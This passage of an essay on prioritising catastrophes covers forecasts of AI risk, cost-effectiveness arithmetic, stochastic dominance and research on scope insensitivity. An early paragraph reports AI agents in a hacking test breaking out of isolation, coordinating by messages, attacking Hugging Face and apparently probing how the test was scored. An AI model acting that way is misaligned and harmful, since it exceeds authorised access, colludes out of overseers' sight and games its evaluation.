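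It is unclear which group deserves more trust, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were answered within a few years, and nobody has a track record of predicting events as far away as 2100. The two groups agree much more about smaller disasters. On FRI's 2026 panel, the median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median expert gave 62%.

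In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The incident shows that agents can work together to go beyond what they are authorised to do. It is much weaker evidence of permanent loss. Case F requires AI systems that take power and can never be removed, whereas this attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, and people stopped it.

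### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Even a likely catastrophe is a poor use of money if nobody can prevent it. Effective altruists often compare problems by scale, tractability and neglectedness. These terms can be vague, but they become exact if each stands for a ratio:

- Scale is the good done for each 1% of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage of the problem solved for each 1% increase in resources.
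- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra dollar.

Multiplying the three factors cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", which leaves the good done per extra dollar.

The table compares malaria with extinction by AI, counting only people now alive. For malaria, suppose the world spends $4 billion a year and 1% more money would prevent 1% of the 500,000 deaths. For AI, suppose there is a 5% chance that it kills all 8 billion people, the world has spent $1 billion on prevention, and further money reduces the risk at Kosonen's rate. An extra $10 million then lowers the chance of extinction by one in 10 million, which is 0.0002% of the 5% risk.

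| | Malaria | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 5,000 lives per 1% solved | 4 million lives per 1% solved |
| Tractability | 1% solved per 1% more money | 0.0002% solved per 1% more money |
| Neglectedness | 1% more money per $40 million | 1% more money per $10 million |
| Cost per life saved | $8,000 | $12,500 |

AI has 800 times the scale and four times the neglectedness of malaria, but it ranks slightly lower because it is 5,000 times less tractable. People who score each factor from one to ten and add the scores would miss this, because a low tractability score would lower AI's total by only a few points.

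Neglectedness matters because early money usually achieves more than later money. If tractability stays the same while total spending doubles, each additional dollar does half as much good. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the survey of 272 experts, told MIT Sloan that AI safety might remain neglected partly because competition leaves laboratories and governments with little incentive to invest in it.

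### How many lives a dollar buys

Including future people increases the scale enormously. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, works out the value of preventing engineered pandemics. He takes the superforecasters' 1% chance of extinction this century and assumes that biotechnology accounts for a tenth of it. He then uses Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimate that $250 billion would cut the biological risk by 1%:

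0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10^-5

10^-5 / 250,000,000,000 = 4 × 10^-17 per dollar.

If 10^17 lives are at stake (10 billion per century for a billion years), each dollar spent on preventing pandemics saves four lives in expectation. Public health programmes in poor countries can save a life for about $3,500, so preventing pandemics looks 14,000 times more cost-effective. Nearly all of that advantage comes from counting future people. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the same spending costs about $3 million per life saved.

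A similar sum for AI needs four inputs. Let the risk of permanent loss from AI be 5%, and let $1 billion remove 0.02% of that risk, which matches Kosonen's 1 in 100,000. Let there be a 1% chance that a vast future follows, with 10^17 lives in it. The result is

0.05 × 0.0002 × 0.01 × 10^17 / 1,000,000,000 = 10 lives per dollar.

The next table changes one input at a time. The range for risk comes from Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups. The low figure for the effect of money comes from the pandemic estimate, and the high figure comes from Benjamin Todd's 2017 estimate that $100 billion could cut total extinction risk by one percentage point. The range for q is invented. The range for the size of the future comes from Bostrom's estimates for biological humans.

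| Input | Middle value | Range | Lives per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from AI | 5% | 0.12% to 20% | 0.24 to 40 |
| Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | 0.02% | 0.004% to 0.2% | 2 to 100 |
| Chance that a vast future follows | 1% | 0.1% to 50% | 1 to 500 |
| Lives in that future | 10^17 | 10^16 to 10^32 | 1 to 10^16 |

The number of future lives affects the estimate far more than any other input, changing it by a factor of 10^16. The disagreement between experts and superforecasters changes it by a factor of about 170. At $3,500 per life, public health saves about 0.0003 lives per dollar. AI safety saves about 0.0005 lives per dollar even with all four inputs at their lowest, so it still ranks higher.

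The ranking is less secure than this suggests, because even the lowest inputs imply 10^13 expected future lives. If the danger instead stays at 20% per century forever, the expected number of future lives is only about 50 billion. Even with the middle values for risk and for the effect of money, AI safety spending would then save about one life per $2,000, close to the figure for public health.

Uncertainty about the size of the future usually raises its expected value, but Tarsney also says that extreme estimates often come from simple models, such as one in which surviving this century guarantees a billion years, and that more realistic models usually give lower estimates.

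The table is also based on the assumption that spending on safety helps, but it might do harm, for example by making a dangerous system seem safe enough to release. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of lowering the risk by some amount and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. Its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if success were certain. If the chances were reversed, the project would do harm in expectation, and more harm the more lives the future could hold. When choosing between projects, whether the money reduces the risk at all matters more than whether the future holds 10^17 or 10^32 lives.

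### Why other rules often agree with expected value

People who do not maximise expected value may see no reason to accept such calculations. The standard axioms of rational choice do not even require anyone to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives to a 51% chance of saving ten. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Tarsney tries to derive much stronger conclusions from the weak principle that one should never choose a stochastically dominated option. An option is stochastically dominated if an alternative is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some.

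He begins with a gamble that saves two lives if a fair coin lands heads and causes one death if it lands tails. Taken alone, the gamble does not dominate doing nothing, because it has a better chance of saving two lives but doing nothing is certain to avoid a death.

Now suppose that what matters is the total value of the world, including lives in the distant past and perhaps on other planets. Nobody can change those lives, and nobody knows how much value they contain. For any target total, the gamble makes the difference in reaching it if the rest of the world falls short by two lives or less and the coin lands heads. It causes the world to miss the target if the rest of the world meets it with less than one life to spare and the coin lands tails.

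The range in which the gamble helps is twice as wide as the range in which it hurts. If no background total is more than twice as likely as any other within three lives of it, the gamble raises the chance of reaching every target, so it dominates doing nothing. This requires little uncertainty. If the probabilities fall off exponentially on both sides of a central peak, the middle half of the distribution only needs to span six lives. The probabilities must not fall off much faster than exponentially, which rules out a normal distribution.

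The same is true of other gambles. In *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise*, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz (2018) independently proved that enough background risk can make the option with the higher average stochastically dominant.

For long shots, Tarsney derives an approximate rule. Compare saving s lives for certain with a probability p of an astronomical gain. The long shot dominates if

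p > s / (spread of the background value),

where the spread is the width of the middle half of the distribution.

For example, suppose the choice is between one sure life and a long shot that succeeds with probability p, with a spread of 10^14 lives and a target in the middle of the distribution. The sure life decides whether the target is met only if the rest of the world falls short of it by less than one life, which has a probability of about 0.5/10^14. The long shot decides it if the long shot succeeds and the rest of the world falls short by almost any amount, which has a probability of about 0.5 × p. The long shot is therefore better if p is above 10^-14.

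A spread of 10^14 lives is in line with Tarsney's figures. Roughly 100 billion humans have lived, and nobody knows how good their lives were on average, so the uncertainty from humans alone is billions of lives. Other vertebrates have been vastly more numerous, and Tarsney gives each of them, on average, at least a ten-thousandth of a human's weight.

The next table applies the rule to $3,500, which is enough to save one life through public health, assuming a 1% chance that a vast future follows.

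| Basis for the estimate | Chance of preventing the loss | Chance that a vast future also follows | Above 10^-14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarsney's pandemic figures | 1.4 × 10^-13 | 1.4 × 10^-15 | No |
| Kosonen's rate for AI safety | 3.5 × 10^-11 | 3.5 × 10^-13 | Yes |
| Todd's rate for all extinction risks | 3.5 × 10^-10 | 3.5 × 10^-12 | Yes |

Tarsney thinks the long shot probably stochastically dominates in real cases like these, since even a 1% credence in Todd's estimate raises the chance above the threshold. Most versions of bounded utility and tail discounting respect stochastic dominance, so someone who holds one of them would also have to prefer the long shot here, as someone maximizing expected value would.

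The agreement ends when the probability is too small for the sacrifice. Giving up a million sure lives would require a probability of at least one in 100 million. Wilkinson's donor can either prevent one death from malaria or take a one in 10^100 chance of an immense gain, and that chance is far below the threshold. Stochastic dominance does not require the donor to take it, however large the gain, although fanaticism would.

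The result also depends on adding up value impartially across the whole world. Contractualists who compare individual complaints don't do this, nor do people with person-affecting views. Many donors care about how much good they do rather than about the total value of the world. For them, lives that ended long ago are irrelevant to the choice and don't change how to weigh a tiny chance of preventing extinction.

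## How people judge losses of different sizes

People's concern about a loss, and their willingness to pay to prevent it, tend to rise far less than the size of the loss. Psychologists and economists call this scope insensitivity. If every life counts equally, a million deaths are 1,000 times as bad as 1,000 deaths, but few people feel 1,000 times worse about them. This matters for ranking catastrophes because many arguments about vast losses rely on what seems right, and someone who feels much the same about a million deaths and a billion may judge such cases badly.

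### Paying to save birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska, and Exxon expected claims for harm to wildlife that most Americans would never see. Economists can value such wildlife by contingent valuation, a survey method that asks people how much they would pay to protect it. Exxon funded tests of the method's accuracy. *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the most famous of these tests.

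Researchers surveyed 1,205 people at two shopping malls near Atlanta about migrating birds that land in ponds of waste oil and die. A new regulation would require covers for the ponds. Three groups each read a different figure for how many deaths the covers would prevent each year: 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000.

| Deaths prevented per year | Answers used | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|
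| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 |

The first group offered 4 cents a bird on average. At that rate the last group would have offered $8,000 each.

Nobody should expect offers of $8,000. As a commenter on the forum page *Scope insensitivity* points out, a person who would pay $100 to save ten swans can't pay $1 million to save 100,000, however much the swans are worth. But a limited budget doesn't explain the flat results in Atlanta, because people could have afforded to offer 80 cents for 2,000 birds, $8 for 20,000 and $80 for 200,000.

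Desvousges had expected the survey to pass the test easily. The results are noisy because individual offers varied enormously and the researchers set aside 350 answers, mostly because people gave no figure, refused on principle to pay or named implausibly large sums. The researchers estimated that the modelled differences would have needed samples at least twice as large to become statistically significant. A larger survey might therefore have shown that people do offer a little more for 200,000 birds, but $8 more is a very small response to a hundredfold increase.

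### Why larger numbers have so little effect

People may picture one exhausted, oil-soaked bird and decide how much to offer based on how that picture makes them feel. The picture is the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds die. *Frozen by stress* describes an experiment by Hsee and Rottenstreich that fits this explanation. When they presented pandas in a way that aroused emotion, people offered about as much to save one panda as to save four. When they represented the pandas with dots, people offered more to save four.

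*Frozen by stress* also cites evidence that people become less sensitive to scope after reminders of death. If so, a questionnaire about mass death may reduce the sensitivity it is supposed to measure.

Another explanation is diminishing sensitivity. People may respond less to each additional death as the total rises, just as they notice an extra candle less in a bright room than in a dark one. *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, 1997) calls this "psychophysical numbing". In two of its studies, people judged a programme that saved a fixed number of lives to be more beneficial when fewer lives were at risk overall. In another, people said how many lives a medical treatment would have to save to deserve a fixed amount of funding, and they set the number much higher when the disease had more potential victims.

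Diminishing sensitivity can't fully explain the bird results. Even if concern rose only with the logarithm of the number of deaths, offers that began at $80 for 2,000 birds should have risen to $104 for 20,000 and $128 for 200,000.

The medical results also fit a concern for proportions. A treatment that saves 1,000 people out of 2,000 removes half of a problem, while one that saves 1,000 out of 100,000 removes only 1% and may seem pointless. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes it as well established that people become less willing to help a given number of victims as the number they cannot help grows. Someone who thinks this way can rank a local programme above a global one that saves many more people.

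Concern may even fall as the number of victims rises. *Compassion Fade*, a 2014 paper on donations to children in need, proposes that as more lives are at risk, the value people place on saving them rises more and more slowly and then sometimes declines. *Psychic Numbing and Mass Atrocity* (Slovic, Zionts and colleagues, 2013) discusses the genocide in Darfur as a case where the death toll aroused little feeling and so moved few people to act.

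### Whether the bird study is typical

Many economists who use contingent valuation think the bird study is misleading. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, found more than 30 tests that compared separate groups, although critics of the method had claimed that almost none existed beyond their own. He argued that careful survey design can generally avoid insensitivity to scope.

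A poor survey can make people look insensitive to the size of a loss when they are reasoning well. Suppose one group is asked to pay to protect a habitat for two endangered species, and another to protect the same habitat for five. If all five species live there, the first group may reasonably assume that their money would protect all five. People may also doubt that a very ambitious programme would work. In a companion survey by Desvousges and colleagues, people offered no more to limit the damage from all oil spills than from small ones alone, but Carson notes that the survey described prevention as less likely to succeed for large spills.

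He also points out that the bird questionnaires described the three numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the population. Someone who mainly wanted the species to survive had little reason to pay more for the largest programme, since none of the three would determine whether it did.

Carson re-examined some of the data and found less insensitivity than had been reported. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had claimed that people in Toronto would pay only slightly more to protect fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a difference of 50%. After removing the most extreme offers from the Atlanta data, he estimated an expected offer of about $48 for 2,000 birds and $64 for 200,000. He still thinks that anyone willing to accept a quick survey in a shopping mall should count the Atlanta study as evidence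 of insensitivity.

The next table uses figures that Carson gives for two other surveys. In one, Schkade and Payne asked 87 people to think aloud while answering the same questions about birds. In the other, people said what they would pay to keep developers out of wilderness areas. The last column assumes that each tenfold increase in size raises the average offer by the same percentage.

| Survey | Increase in size | Average offer | Rise per tenfold increase |
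|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, shopping malls | 100 times | $80 to $88 | 5% |
| Birds, thinking aloud, without the two largest offers | 100 times | $54 to $88 | 28% |
| One wilderness area or all 57 | About 10 times | $29 to $79 | 176% |

An offer proportional to size would rise by 900% for each tenfold increase. Carson is right that people usually respond to size and that economic theory alone doesn't determine how strongly they should. But his best case in the table is far from proportional. If people judged deaths as these respondents judged wilderness, they would think extinction (case G) about seven times as bad as a pandemic that kills 100 million (case C), although it kills 80 times as many. If they judged deaths as the shoppers in Atlanta judged birds, they would think extinction about 10% worse than the pandemic.

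### What people think of extinction

How much worse it would be for everyone to die than for 99% of people to die depends mostly on the future that would be lost. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's claim that most people would see a smaller difference between these two outcomes than between peace and the death of 99%. They surveyed a total of 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and students at the University of Oxford.

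Schubert and colleagues asked participants to rank three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, one that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. The researchers chose 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Most participants ranked the outcomes in that order, and they then said whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. The researchers counted those who chose the second and third as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

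Other participants saw one of four altered versions. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile but killed nobody. The third, about long-term consequences, reminded participants that humanity could recover from the loss of 80% of people and go on to a long future. The fourth, the utopian version, said that any survivors' descendants would live for a very long time in a world without war, crime or sadness.

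| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | — |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | — |
| Long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | — |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted what most people would say. Schubert and colleagues think that people focus on the victims and overlook the future. When the victims are zebras, or when nobody dies immediately, people have less immediate suffering to think about, and more of them find extinction uniquely bad. The evidence from sterilisation is weaker, because the increase among Americans narrowly missed statistical significance.

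The reminder about the future is the most informative change, because it adds little except a fact that people may have forgotten. In both countries, it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people who answered the original question had not thought carefully about the value of the future. Another sign of this is that people who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That is only a correlation, though, and people who are good at puzzles can be wrong about ethics.

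Even after the reminder, half of the Britons and most of the Americans disagreed with Parfit. These percentages leave out anyone who ranked the three outcomes in an unexpected order. With those people included, the share of Britons who agreed with him is 39% after the reminder and 67% for the utopian future.

In the utopian version, participants read that survivors were certain to recover and have a wonderful future, and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture forever. Because these changes were made together, the result doesn't show how much each one matters. Roughly a quarter of the Britons and a third of the Americans still thought the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. They are very unlikely to have overlooked the future, so some may hold something like the person-affecting view. In a separate study, 183 Americans rated whether an extra happy person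 makes the world better, and their average answer was close to the middle of the scale.

People who work on existential risk, or care most about it, answered very differently. Of the 28 who saw the original version and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues recruited them through effective altruist newsletters and groups, so they may already have known Parfit's argument.

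### Where the public puts extinction among other problems

People can think human extinction would be terrible and still want the government to work on something else first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 2,147 people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society. But when another American sample ranked eight issues, reducing that risk came sixth.

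| Issue | Average rank, from 1 (most important) to 8 |
|---|---|
| Healthcare | 2.6 |
| Poverty | 2.8 |
| Education | 3.5 |
| Homelessness | 4.2 |
| Law and order | 5.1 |
| Human extinction | 5.3 |
| Transport | 5.9 |
| Car crashes | 6.7 |

People's ranks for extinction varied more than their ranks for any other issue, which the average doesn't show. The median American thought the world should spend 11% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction, and guessed that it now spends 2%.

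Extinction ranked low even though participants generally thought it was possible and that humanity could make it less likely. The median estimate of its probability this century was 5% among Americans and 15% among Chinese participants, and 92% of Americans in one sample thought humanity could do something to reduce that probability. But the median American said the probability would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

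These thresholds are hard to reconcile with counting deaths. A 30% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 2.4 billion lives, so someone who required an expected loss that large would never give top priority to a disaster that was certain to kill 2 billion. People could set a high threshold for another reason, such as doubt that governments would spend the money well. Coleman and colleagues asked respondents whether people could reduce the risk, but not in enough detail to tell how much respondents thought each dollar would achieve.

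Coleman and colleagues listed AI as one of several possible causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, so their results do not show where people would rank AI alone. 80,000 Hours' *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* reports more worry about AI than 80,000 Hours had expected. The American public's list of possible causes of extinction also included acts of God, infertility and alien invasion, the last two of which 80,000 Hours considers quite unlikely. Worrying about a cause is also different from ranking it above healthcare.

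### What this does to arguments from intuition

Someone might feel that no number of future lives could justify letting 1,000 people die today for a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction. People who favour adding up lives can answer that we would feel this even if it were false, because we cannot feel how much larger 10^16 lives is than 1,000. Wilkinson similarly distrusts the intuition that favours bednets, although he stresses how people treat small probabilities.

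A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong this debunking argument could be. Someone might start by giving a 50% probability to the claim that the value of lives adds up without limit. If people would have the contrary feeling 90% of the time when the claim is true and 95% of the time when it is false, then the feeling is almost no evidence against the claim, since it lowers the probability only to 49%.

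The argument removes one objection to adding up lives, but gives no reason to add them up. It also doesn't answer objections that don't depend on imagining large numbers. The coin games that lead a fanatic to choose what is sure to be worse are matters of logic, so they would be just as much of a problem for someone who could picture 10^16 people. The argument affects only part of Curran's railway case. Someone who thinks 100 passengers' delays cannot outweigh a man's life has not failed to imagine a large number, because 100 people fit in one carriage. Scope insensitivity casts doubt only on extending that judgment from 100 passengers to any number.

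People who want to add up lives also rely on intuition. Their belief that each life counts equally comes from thinking about small groups, and they extend it to populations too large for anyone to imagine. Multiplication is reliable at any size, but the result still depends on the assumption that value keeps adding up.

Some people defend the flat responses by arguing that value is bounded, so further losses eventually add little and concern should level off. If the value of saving x birds is x/(x + b), then b must be about 200 to match the bird study's average offers of $80 for 2,000 birds and $88 for 200,000. Saving 200 birds would then be half as good as saving an unlimited number. It is hard to believe anyone would accept that on reflection.

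The bounds that philosophers take seriously are much higher and barely affect choices on the scale of these experiments. For example, if the badness of x deaths is x/(x + 10^10), then 200,000 deaths are almost exactly 100 times as bad as 2,000. Extinction is 45 times as bad as C, instead of 80 times. So bounded utility doesn't justify the flat responses to thousands of deaths, and someone can think those responses are mistaken and still accept a bound on how bad vast losses can be.

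A better defence is that people care about things other than the number of lives. They may want a species to survive, which gives them no reason to pay much more for 200,000 birds than for 2,000. They may want the same for humanity. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues found that people preferred a small population that lasted a very long time to a larger one that lasted a shorter time. One example is a million people at a time for 300,000 years, which contains as many years of life as 10 billion people for 30 years. Someone with this preference has a reason to rank G far above D even if they reject Bostrom's sums, as long as they expect the survivors of D to recover.

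Feelings can also make catastrophes seem worse than they should. Psychologists use "dread" for the special fear of disasters that seem uncontrollable and kill many people at once. People who react to a vivid image of a disaster may also neglect its probability, because they picture a pandemic the same way whether its chance is 1% or 0.01%. For case C, a 1% chance means a million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance means 10,000. Someone who worries equally about both might rank the 0.01% risk above malaria, which kills 500,000 people a year.

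The surveys show that people's estimates of the probability of extinction are unstable, though they do not measure how much dread raises public concern about it. In a study by Coleman and colleagues, participants who were taught about expected value gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of extinction this century, compared with 12% among those who had no lesson. Someone who corrects for insensitivity to numbers without checking the probability could make their ranking worse.

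### Getting judgements that follow size

The simplest remedy is to show people several losses together. Participants in the bird study didn't know that other groups were given larger or smaller numbers, so someone asked about 20,000 birds had nothing to compare that number with. Kevin Boyle, who co-wrote the study, notes in a foreword to its 2010 edition that shoppers can normally compare alternatives. He cites a study in which people who chose among several options were more sensitive to size than people in a parallel contingent valuation survey. He warns, however, that this method may also inflate the amounts people say they would pay.

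A telephone survey by Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, which Carson reprints, shows how much a comparison can change people's answers. One group first said what it would pay for environmental services in general, then how much of that was for disaster preparedness, and finally how much was for rescue equipment and personnel. The other two groups started further down the list. The table gives the average amounts.

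| Service | Began with environmental services | Began with disaster preparedness | Began with rescue equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $136 | — | — |
| Disaster preparedness | $29 | $152 | — |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14 | $75 | $123 |

The amounts fall steeply down each column, where the same people compared a broad service with its parts. However, they had to divide a total, so they could hardly give more for the parts than for the whole. The three groups' first answers are nearly equal, although the services differ greatly in breadth. The value of rescue equipment ranges from $14 to $123, depending on which service people were asked about first. Economists expect some change of this kind, because people who have already paid for one service have less money and less need for the next. Comparison can therefore help people put losses in order, but the amounts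 they give still depend on how the questions begin.

Letting people compare a smaller and a larger loss doesn't always make them respond to the difference either. *Internal and external scope in willingness-to-pay estimates for threatened and endangered wildlife* (1999) reports that people who valued both a smaller and a larger set of species did not offer significantly more to protect the larger one. When separate groups each valued one set, the group with the larger set did offer significantly more. This pattern was the opposite of what the researchers expected.

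Coleman and colleagues asked participants how likely extinction would have to be to become the top priority. Some participants first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of one million, which lowered their median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5%. The world has 8,000 times as many people as the city, so by expected deaths alone, even someone who would prioritize the city disaster only if it were certain should set a threshold of 0.0125% for extinction. The median after the comparison was still hundreds of times higher.

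It also did not change how they ranked extinction against healthcare and other issues. The 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value didn't either, although 85% of those who took it solved at least two of three practice problems. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be relatively fixed, but their own data give some reason to doubt this. On a scale from −3 to +3, where positive scores favour work on extinction, the untreated group averaged +0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other. The two experiments used different samples and slightly different wording, and one of these differences may have affected the ranking more than either lesson did.

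Another possible remedy is to ask for a ratio, such as how many disasters the size of B would be as bad as one C, so that people at least have to consider both numbers. But asking for a number is not enough by itself, since Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues asked how many lives a treatment must save and still found numbing. A ratio question might do better if it listed both death tolls and asked people to justify any answer far from 200, the ratio between them, though none of these experiments tested that.

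Severity scales that rise by powers of ten have a different purpose, which is to make the arithmetic easy. On such a scale, a loss's level is the base-10 logarithm of the number of deaths. A year of malaria is at 5.7, C is at 8 and G is at 9.9. The same scale can include probability, because

log₁₀(expected deaths) = log₁₀(deaths) + log₁₀(probability).

A 1% chance subtracts 2 from an event's score, and a 0.1% chance subtracts 3. A 1% chance of C therefore scores 6 and a 0.1% chance of G scores 6.9, both above a year of malaria, which scores 5.7. The expected deaths from that chance of G are 16 times those from a year of malaria.

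Readers may take a level of 9.9 to be less than twice as bad as a level of 5.7, when it stands for 16,000 times as many deaths. A committee that averaged such levels with scores for cost or public concern would give too little weight to the largest losses, as numbing does. It can avoid this by printing the number of deaths beside each level and converting levels back to deaths before it compares programmes.

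Slovic and colleagues conclude that people cannot rely on their feelings to respond to mass atrocities. They call for laws and institutions that commit governments to act on reasoned analysis. A government could do the same for catastrophes by deciding how large an expected loss requires a response before officials know which disaster they will be judging.
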